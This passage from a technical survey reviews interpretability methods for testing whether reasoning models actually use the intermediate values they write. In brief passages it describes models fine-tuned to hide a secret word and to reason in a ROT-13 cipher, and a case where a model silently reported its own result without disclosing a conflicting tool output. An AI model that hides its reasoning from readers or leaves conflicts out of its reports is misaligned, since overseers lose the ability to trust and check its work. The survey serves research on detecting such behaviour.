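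A general model may also be able to solve the problem without the written value. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed numbers and operators in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google. The edits led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, the school math problems, but changing numbers in multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. Adding one to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it. The model can often solve GSM8K problems directly from the question, so the 3.9% is weak evidence about how it uses values it needs. The 64.5% may overstate how often the model used the new value, because it counts any wrong answer, not just the one that follows from the new value.

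Jia and Mu also asked a language model to judge whether each remaining trace had ignored the edit or corrected it. The share judged to have ignored the edit ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Predicting an exact number avoids most of this uncertainty.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used a program to compute the output expected after an edit. They tested 12 models with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. One task was to trace a short piece of code and give its output. If the code returns 2y and the trace contains y = 4, changing the 4 to 7 should change the output from 8 to 14. Qwen3-235B's output matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 55% and 35%. The code was still in the prompt, and the larger model was probably better at running it without the trace.

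Most of the gap disappeared when the models could instead pass the trace to a tool that computed the output. So the models were able to read the edited values, although copying a trace into a tool call is easier than calculating with it.

### Editing values in reasoning traces

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 55–78% of GSM8K traces from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the model then gave the correct final answer. In one case, the reasoning concluded $20 and the model then answered $18. These models explicitly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder competition problems.

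Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. The models also recovered on newly written problems, which makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation, and they recovered even when the researchers hid the question. But the reasoning may still have restated the quantities in the problem, so the models could have solved it again while writing the final answer. An investigator who checked only the final answer would conclude that the models hadn't used the wrong value, although it had determined the result of the reasoning. Recording the result of the reasoning as well as the final answer avoids this mistake.

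The location of the edit matters. Jia and Mu edited the solution that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes after its reasoning, and the model gave a wrong answer after only 5.1% of edits on GSM8K. The intact reasoning still contained the correct values, so the model may have used those without detecting the edit.

Other models openly reject edits. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reports that expressions of doubt became more common right after an edit and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. Reading those sentences can help the investigator tell whether the model rejected the edited value or just didn't use it.

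The wording of the edit also affects the result. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted steps that moved each answer option to the next letter, so they knew which letter the model should choose if it accepted the change. They counted a trace as faithful if the model followed the new labels and changed its answer to match, or if it explicitly rejected them and kept its answer. On graduate-level science questions, 29–46% of traces were faithful, depending on the model, when the inserted step read like ordinary reasoning, compared with 40–69% when it read like a revision of an earlier step. Presenting a new value as a correction may therefore work better than overwriting the old one, but it leaves the old value in the text.

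### Designing a test for a general model

An artificial task can make the expected answer clear without fine-tuning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. When they changed one written name, 88.2% of answers changed to the name that the list then implied. This is good evidence that an ordinary model can use written values as the text suggests, at least in simple lookups.

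When they left the text unchanged and transplanted hidden states from a run with the other name, only 76.9% of answers changed as predicted. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps. But transplanting the hidden states for the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers, so part of the difference probably comes from the limits of transplants.

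Finding the values is often the hardest part in ordinary traces. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic tasks because intermediate results are difficult to identify in GSM8K and MATH. The investigator should change every mention of the value before the cut, and any earlier results that would reveal the original value.

Researchers also disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. In Jia and Mu's experiments with Gemma, early edits caused wrong answers more often than late ones (33.5% versus 22.5%), while *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes late errors as more damaging, so it makes sense to test several positions. At each position, the investigator should also regenerate the trace under two other conditions, one with no edit and one with a change to a number the calculation doesn't use. If the answer often changes in these runs too, ordinary sampling or the disruption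 any edit causes could explain part of the result.

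## Tracing which attention heads and internal features carry information forward

When Zhu and colleagues changed a written carry from 2 to 4, the next digit of the product changed as predicted. Some part of the network must have brought the new carry to the position where the model wrote that digit. Only attention moves information between positions, so the search starts with the attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. One head might attend mostly to the previous word, while another attends to earlier mentions of the same name. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

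### Finding receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues found receiver heads by measuring how strongly each head's attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences. A trace of 4,200 tokens gives every head almost 9 million attention weights, so they first reduced these to one number per sentence:

1. For each head and each pair of sentences, average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences. Leave out those fewer than four sentences away, which tend to attend to it because they are close.
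3. Compute the kurtosis of these averages in each trace, and take the mean over all traces.

Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If a(s) is the attention that sentence s receives and ā is the mean over n sentences, then

kurtosis = (1/n) · Σ (a(s) − ā)⁴ / [(1/n) · Σ (a(s) − ā)²]².

In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that gives all its attention to one sentence has a kurtosis of about 98, while a head that divides its attention equally among 50 sentences has a kurtosis of 1.

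Some heads would score high by chance, so Bogdan and colleagues computed the scores separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.67, so how strongly a head concentrates on a few sentences is fairly stable across problems. Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between the top 16 heads was 0.60, compared with 0.45 between randomly chosen heads, so most of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

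Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received very little. The ranking was the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the researchers used the top 64 heads because the differences were clearer than with fewer. In the hexadecimal trace, attention peaked at sentences that began a calculation or stated a main conclusion. These peaks split the trace into sensible parts, such as converting the number to decimal, counting the bits and rechecking the conversion.

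Receiver-head scores take little compute because the attention weights come from a single pass over the finished trace, but the scores only weakly predict a sentence's influence. Their rank correlation with a sentence's effect on later sentences was 0.22 for effects measured by resampling and 0.19 for effects measured by attention suppression.

A sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence competes for attention with more sentences before it, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position explained their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences. Since plans and checks tend to fall in different parts of a trace, an investigator should compare sentences at similar positions.

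### Removing the heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter for the answer by removing them from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and running the model 16 times on each of 32 competition problems. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
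| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads, whether receiver heads or others, made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points more than removing 512 other heads (p = 0.02). But removing 512 heads of either kind lowered accuracy by at least 27 points, so most of the drop came from losing a quarter of the model's heads. The experiment supports a modest extra role for receiver heads as a group, but it doesn't show that any one of them carries a particular piece of information.

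It is also unclear whether reasoning training creates these heads. On the same traces, the top heads in the Qwen-14B reasoning model gave the most-attended sentences about 1.8 times as much attention as the top heads in the base model did. The same comparison for the Llama model showed no difference.

### Why an attention weight isn't evidence of use

A head multiplies the value at each earlier position by that position's attention weight, then adds up the results. A position with a large weight can therefore contribute less than one with a small weight. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Later layers may then cancel what the head has added or not use it. Because the weights must add up to one, a head also gives weight to some positions even when none of them is relevant.

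The attended position may also hold results from earlier text. Punctuation marks may have held such results in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, and filler tokens could too. The attention weight doesn't show which of these results the head carries.

Raw attention also includes many routes that never reach the answer. Dong and colleagues handle this by giving each token i a score h(i) for how much of its influence arrives there. If W(i,k) is the attention that token k pays to token i, then h = 1 for answer tokens and

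h(i) = Σ W(i,k) · h(k)

for all others, where the sum covers the tokens after i. They then replace each weight with W(i,k) · h(k) / h(i). Suppose two later tokens each attend to token i with a weight of 0.4, and their own scores are 0.5 and 0. Then h(i) = 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.2, and the new weights are 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0. All of the influence now follows the route that reaches the answer. This removes dead ends, but it still treats attention weight as a measure of how much information moves.

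### The shuffled-text control

An answer token might attend to the reasoning simply because of where the reasoning appears in the text. To test this, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured how much the final-answer token attended to the reasoning at each layer, before and after shuffling the reasoning's sentences. For each version, they calculated how far this attention dropped, apparently from earlier to later layers, and then subtracted the drop on the shuffled text from the drop on the original. They took a difference of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model was responding to the content, and a smaller difference as a sign that it was responding only to position.

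| Model | School math (GSM8K) | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 points | 3–19 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 points | 5–15 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 points | 0–6 points |

The study used only 50 examples per task and three models of at most 8 billion parameters, all running at reduced numerical precision. Basu and Chakraborty chose the 7-point threshold from a gap in these same results, and both larger models are right at the threshold on GSM8K. The ordering of the models is plausible, but the classification of any one result is uncertain.

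Shuffling also tests something narrower than content, because it keeps every sentence. If a model looks up "B = 5" by its label, its attention might barely change when that sentence moves, even though it reads the number. The smallest model's difference on GSM8K was zero, yet removing a single sentence of reasoning changed its answer 55% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this model uses the text by position without reading it, but it seems at least as likely that the attention measure missed what the model was using. Reasoning from another problem with the same layout and different numbers would be a better control for studying stored values.

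They also examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15 problems. At the answer position, the logit lens's top token stopped changing at layer 7 of 28, while similarity to the hidden states of the reasoning peaked at layer 26. They infer that the answer was fixed before information from the reasoning arrived. But by layer 7 the answer position has already been through several attention steps, any of which could have copied a result from the text, and high similarity in a late layer doesn't show when information arrives.

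### When the model computes each value

Probes and activation patching give better evidence about the route information takes, if the investigator knows which values to look for. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used both on short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three examples, the model wrote its steps in a fixed format. It copied both equations, gave the result "B = 5", repeated the equation for A, substituted 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and ended with "A = 6".

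All values were single digits. For every variable, token position and layer, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing sums such as 2 + 3 = 5. They counted a value as computed at the first position where a probe at any layer was right more than 90% of the time.

The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached in Qwen2.5-7B before and after the model began writing. The first three rows come from the problem type "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2".

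| Value | Calculations needed | Before writing | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the answer | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| A value stated in the problem | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A sum that the answer doesn't need | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Probes could not read the answer when the model had only read the problem. They could read it only during the written steps, a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on problems with two calculations. On these problems, five of the nine models had the same best probe accuracy for the answer before the model started writing, 17.8%. This exact match suggests that the probes found no information about the answer and just predicted the most common digit.

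Before the writing began, probes recovered values that need only one calculation about half the time, and 67% of the time in Qwen2.5-32B. The models had evidently done part of this work while reading the problem, but under the 90% threshold these values count as not yet computed. When the examples skipped the repeated equations and gave only "B = 5, A = 6", accuracy for B before writing rose from 50.5% to 69.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the model computes more in advance when the format calls for less writing.

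The probes never reliably recovered the unneeded sum in the table's last row, although the model could have computed it at any time. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't compute values it won't need. If so, an investigator can't assume that hidden states contain everything that can be inferred from the text so far.

When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probes had often detected the right one at an earlier position. This shows that the model can fail to write a value that probes can read, though the researchers don't know why this happens.

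### The route from one written step to the next

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to find where each written value came from. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with the same layout, such as "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" and "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", whose answers are 6 and 7. They copied some hidden states from the second run into the first and checked whether the model gave 7 instead of 6. Each patch covered one equation and four neighboring layers, so nine equations and 28 layers required 63 patches for each value. Patching each token and layer separately would have required well over a thousand. They kept the text fixed and had the model generate only the token under study.

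Patching the written steps changed the final answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. For the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", the intermediate results were as follows:

- The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the written "B = 2 + 3" just before it. Patching the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect.
- The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5". Patching the written "B = 2 + 3" no longer mattered, so the model was reading the stored result and not adding 2 and 3 again.

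The second result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a written value works as stored state. In value replacement, a model can also produce the predicted answer by taking the new number from any place it appears, but here the patch shows which equation supplied it.

Two features of the design limit what the patches show. First, each patch replaced every hidden state in an equation at the chosen layers. In the lowest layers, these states contain little besides the tokens themselves, so patching "B = 5" there is close to changing the 5 in the text. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states mix information about the tokens with the results of computation. The overall success of a patch therefore doesn't show whether the model was reading the token itself or something it had computed around it.

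The other is that the written steps repeat the equations from the problem. When the researchers patched "B = 2 + 3" in the problem, the model could still read an intact copy a few tokens back. Leave-one-out attribution has the same difficulty with duplicates. The weak effect of patching the problem statement shows that the model didn't need to look back at it once the copy existed. The numbers still came from the problem originally, but the experiment excluded that route by holding the text fixed. Patching both copies together would show whether the problem statement can serve as a backup.

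Qwen2.5-7B could also solve most of the two-step problems without writing intermediate results. It solved 77.8% when the examples gave only the final answer, compared with 99.5% when it wrote the intermediate results. Kudo and colleagues describe the reasoning as faithful to the final answer. A more cautious reading is that the model uses its written values when they are present, in a format it learned from the examples.

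### Dutta and colleagues' map of heads and layers

An earlier study, *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), found more than one route in Llama-2 7B, a model that writes reasoning when a prompt asks for it. The problems were about invented creatures, so the model couldn't answer from memory. One problem states that all tumpuses are bright, that every lempus is a tumpus and that Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on.

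The researchers split this process into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding which fact to use next, copying a fact from the question, and drawing a new conclusion from two facts. They expected each kind to have its own set of heads. To find these sets, they scored every head by activation patching, then knocked out the rest by replacing each one's output with its average over other inputs. They used averages because setting the outputs to zero had disrupted the model too much.

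The sets of heads overlapped heavily. The set selected for drawing conclusions also handled deciding and copying, and needed the fewest heads to do so. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90% of its accuracy. This is a reason not to look for a single "carry head" or "copying head" in a model of this size, and it fits the small effect of removing 128 heads from the reasoning model.

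The layers divided more clearly. In the first half of the network, heads mixed information between related words, so that the hidden state for "lempus" reflected its link with "tumpus". Linear probes failed to tell related pairs from unrelated ones, but a nonlinear probe could, and it did best at layers 10 to 15. The heads that wrote the answer into the residual stream were all at layer 16 of 32 or later.

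Dutta and colleagues traced these answer-writing heads back to the positions they read from. Several heads wrote the same answer in parallel, some taking it from the question, some from the text the model had just generated, and some from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same word could appear in an unrelated role. The generated text mattered mainly when the model had to draw a conclusion. The model read the question when it had to copy a fact it hadn't yet written down.

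This is compatible with Kudo and colleagues' findings, since in both studies the model uses the question for facts that appear only there and its own text for results it has worked out. However, Dutta and colleagues traced their parallel routes from attention weights and logit lens readings, so these routes are less certain than the ones Kudo and colleagues tested by patching. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multistep reasoning, describes a simpler mechanism called an iteration head, which attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The survey also covers feed-forward neurons that track the state of a problem.

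### Sparse autoencoders

Knowing that a head reads from "B = 5" doesn't show how the network represents the 5. Single entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret because a model represents many more concepts than a vector has entries, and each entry takes part in several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from h. Training minimizes

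‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |h(i)|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term penalizes nonzero entries, and λ sets how strongly. Each entry of h is a feature. In the best cases, a feature is active only for one recognizable thing, such as dollar amounts. Researchers can then patch a few features and leave the rest of the hidden state alone.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, did this with two small models from 2023, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They took school math problems and ran each one twice, once after three worked examples and once alone. In both runs, they recorded the hidden state at layer 2 for the last token of the prompt. They then copied the features that differed most from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer:

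| Features per vector entry | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fell by up to about 8 | Rose by over 2.5 with two features, and by about 1.8 with more |
| 8 | Fell by up to about 3 | Rose by over 3.2 with two features, and by about 2.4 with more |

A rise of 3.2 makes the correct answer about 25 times as likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning prompts create useful internal features only in large enough models.

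Two details weaken this conclusion. The "reasoning" run contained worked examples but no reasoning by the model about the problem itself, so the patched features can't include any intermediate value the model had written. At most, they show how the examples affected the model's processing of the question's last token. The study also tested only two model sizes, so it can't locate a threshold between them.

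In the larger model, copying randomly chosen features, which served as the control, often worked better than copying those that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. But they drew the random features from the whole dictionary, and most of these should be inactive in both runs, so copying them would change nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from passing the hidden state through the autoencoder, which never reconstructs it exactly. A run that encodes and decodes the state without changing any features would show whether it does.

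They also trained separate autoencoders on the two kinds of prompt. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, feature 17 in one run would not correspond to feature 17 in the other, so anyone repeating the experiment should use a single autoencoder for both runs.

The features were not easy to interpret either. The researchers had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are close to zero, so the descriptions barely predict when a typical feature is active.

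To study stored state with this method, an investigator would train one autoencoder on hidden states from real traces, choose two traces that differ in a single written value, and patch features at that value's position. As in value replacement, the investigator would then predict a specific new number, which is a stronger test than looking for a rise in the probability of the correct answer.

### Attribution graphs for single steps

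Sparse autoencoders describe hidden states at one point in the network. An attribution graph shows how features at different layers and positions influence one another and the next token. To build one, researchers first replace each feed-forward step with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the step's output instead of reconstructing its own input. The model's calculations then pass through features that researchers can inspect one by one.

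The graph's nodes are the tokens so far, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. The procedure works backwards from the next token and keeps only the strongest contributions. For example, after "15 + 7 =", the graph might show that the token "15" activates a feature for numbers ending in 5, which makes "22" more likely.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to detect mistakes. They trained transcoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and built one graph for each reasoning step. They trimmed each graph to the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarized it with statistics such as the number of active features, their distribution over the layers, and how densely they were connected. A standard classifier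 used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct.

They compared the result with methods that use the output probabilities or the hidden states. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, and the share of correct steps a method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the errors. "Best other" is the best competing method on each measure.

| Task | AUC, graphs | AUC, best other | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
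|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% | 63% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic, but they are still far from a usable detector. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong. Among 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also wrongly flag about 7,900 correct steps. The signs of an error also differed a lot from task to task, which suggests no general pattern of faulty reasoning.

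The comparison with probes is less convincing than it looks in the table. Zhao and colleagues' probes scored only 0.53–0.56, but they were trained on the average hidden state of each step, and averaging can hide information that sits at one or two tokens. The attention probes that Boppana and colleagues used learn how much weight to give each token, so they would have been a stronger baseline.

Zhao and colleagues also used the analysis to choose individual features to change, and report that changing them corrected wrong steps. This is stronger evidence than prediction because it shows that some of these features affect the result. But they describe the interventions as exploratory, so the results don't establish how reliably such repairs work.

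The most useful part of the graph for research on stored state is which earlier tokens the connections start from, but the classifier's statistics record only how many connections there are. To find out whether a step used "carry 2", an investigator can look for edges from that token to the features that produce the new digit, then change those features to check. Attention heads are not nodes in the graph, so it can show that information came from the carry but not why a head attended to it. The whole graph also describes the model with transcoders in place, which only approximates the original.

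### From one forward pass to thousands of tokens

Most of these methods come from research on how a model predicts a single token, and they are hard to use on long traces, partly because of the amount of data. In a model with 1,920 attention heads, a trace of 4,200 tokens produces about 17 billion attention weights. If a model has 32 layers and 100 active features per layer at each position, an attribution graph for a 200-token text has 640,000 features before trimming. A graph for a 4,200-token text has over 13 million, with about 440 times as many possible connections. Each graph also explains only one prediction, so a whole trace would need thousands of them.

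Joining the graphs is also difficult because the program samples a token between predictions, partly at random. A graph can show why "Wait" had a probability of 30%, but not how the trace would have continued without it. Researchers can find that out by resampling, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

Patching between ordinary traces is difficult because a position in one often has no match in the other. Kudo and colleagues could copy the hidden states of the third equation in one run onto the third equation in another because both runs had the same format. Free-form solutions to similar problems differ in length, wording and order. Editing one value in a finished trace and having the model read both versions keeps the positions matched, as long as the old and new values have the same number of tokens.

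Dutta and colleagues note that when researchers disable one part of a large model, other parts often take over its work. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that in traces of over 10,000 tokens, the model can also recover by correcting an error later in the text. This may be why they had to remove so many heads before accuracy fell. A patch or removal that doesn't affect the final answer may still have changed the next few tokens, so an investigator should measure those too.

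Researchers have mostly responded by choosing simpler material. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would have obscured the steps, and they consider their method too resource-intensive for routine use. Chen and colleagues studied a single token position. Jia and Mu note that circuit tracing, the line of work that produced attribution graphs, is labor-intensive and covers only individual examples, and they gave up its detail to test many more traces. As a result, the most detailed evidence comes from short, regular texts, and nobody has shown that the same routes operate in a trace of several thousand tokens.

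Investigators can use the text-level methods to narrow the search. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, they could build a single graph for the first "19", or patch only the positions where 419,430 appears, instead of tracing every token.

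## Reading hidden states at token positions

After narrowing the search to a few positions, an investigator can try to read the hidden states there, which may hold results that the text never mentions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through "crookedly", they turned the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. From earlier to later layers, "arithmetic" and "math" ranked high first, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

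Several tools can produce such readings from one or more hidden states. They differ in what they output and in what the investigator has to assume.

| Tool | Output | Training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | One answer from a fixed set | Hidden states labeled with the fact | The investigator knows which fact to look for |
| Logit lens | Ranked tokens | None | Middle layers represent words as the last layer does |
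| Jacobian lens | Ranked tokens | None, only averages over sample texts | A state's average effect on the output reveals its content |
| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | Questions about hidden states with known answers | The training carries over to new questions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free description | Rebuilding hidden states from descriptions | A description good enough for rebuilding is also true |

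### Trained probes

Training a probe to detect a carry digit requires many hidden states labeled with the correct carry, so the probe can detect only information that researchers chose to label.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy knows a secret word but must not say it. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. But the same copies supplied both the training and test examples, so a probe could have identified the copy rather than the word. Reasoning traces create the same flaw if states from one trace end up in both sets, so the investigator should hold out whole problems for testing.

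### Two lenses

A transformer multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed matrix W, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state h from a middle layer:

softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This works if the middle layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer. Suppose vectors have two entries, and the last layer represents "seven" as (0, 1) and "wall" as (1, 0). If an earlier layer represents "seven" as (1, 0), the logit lens reads "wall".

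The Jacobian lens corrects for such differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. They then averaged these effects:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t.

The lens computes softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)). In the two-entry example, J would swap the entries and the lens would output "seven". The average covered 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but ten were enough for the lens to beat the logit lens. Its advantage was small on two-step factual questions and large on arithmetic with several operations.

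They also tested the tuned lens, which fits a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicted the next token best but tended to skip intermediate results. On a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 computing three values in order, none of which appeared in the text. The first sum, 21, reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The product, 42, followed about 8% later, and the answer, 49, came only in the final layers.

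Both lenses rank only single tokens, so a value such as 419,430 would appear in pieces at best. The ranking also doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other. If "4", "2" and "carry" all rank high, the investigator still doesn't know which digit is the carry. In roughly the first third of the layers, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise.

### Decoding a cipher

The logit lens can recover words that a model writes in a form readers can't recognize. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They then gave it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, and it writes both in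 cipher.

At each position, the logit lens tended to show the English form of the word the model was about to complete. It was most accurate around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks collected the top token at every position in that layer, removed repeats, and had a small language model turn the result into readable English. A larger model then rated how closely the text matched the true reasoning. It rated text from layer 58 much higher than text from layer 40, and keeping only tokens with high scores improved the ratings.

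This is good evidence that the model still represented English words internally, but the design favored that result because the training data was English reasoning converted letter by letter and the fine-tuning made only a limited change to the weights. A code that develops during reinforcement learning might not match English words at all. The decoded words were also the ones the model was about to write, so the experiment doesn't show that the lens can recover results the model doesn't write.

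### Readings in full sentences

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's hidden states, like the model that Jo used on the car-wash question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token per hidden state, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

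h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The rescaling keeps only the direction of v, so the oracle can't use its length.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. When tested on models trained to hide a secret word, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. The word never appeared in the text, so the oracle had to get it from the hidden states.

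A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes a hidden state in words and a reconstructor that turns the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first trained both on summaries of the text before each hidden state. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the state. If ĥ is the rebuilt vector and h̄ is the average hidden state, the score is

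1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that stored value. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

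The main practical drawback is that the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Models that pass vectors in place of words

Coconut and CODI are designs in which the model reasons without writing words. The final hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next, and after a fixed number of these vectors the model writes its answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied versions that were built on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and used six vectors per problem.

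The first test of whether the models needed the vectors was to make them answer after fewer than six. In one problem, a man fills 5 pails each morning and 6 each afternoon, with 5 liters in each pail, and the model has to work out how much water he collects in a day. With zero to six vectors, the model answered 85, 85, 55, 165, 55, 55 and 55. It reached the correct answer, 55, after two vectors, but gave it consistently only from four onward.

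On logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer without any vectors. Coconut scored 98% on one puzzle set, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76%. Much of Coconut's advantage may therefore have come from its training rather than from the vectors it computes for each problem.

Where the models did need the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected them into the vocabulary and searched for the steps of a known solution. For a problem about puzzles, these might be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They counted numbers given in the question as found. They recovered a full solution for 71–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones.

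The high rate suggests that the models followed ordinary arithmetic steps when they succeeded. The gap is less informative, because every solution searched for ends in the correct answer, and a model that is about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to represent the correct one. Most problems also had several accepted solutions, which makes chance matches more likely. Searching the same vectors for the steps of a different problem would show how often such matches occur.

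Cutting off the last vectors shows that the model depends on something in them. The investigator would still need value replacement to show that the model uses a decoded 30 as the number 30.

### Comparing with a reader of the text

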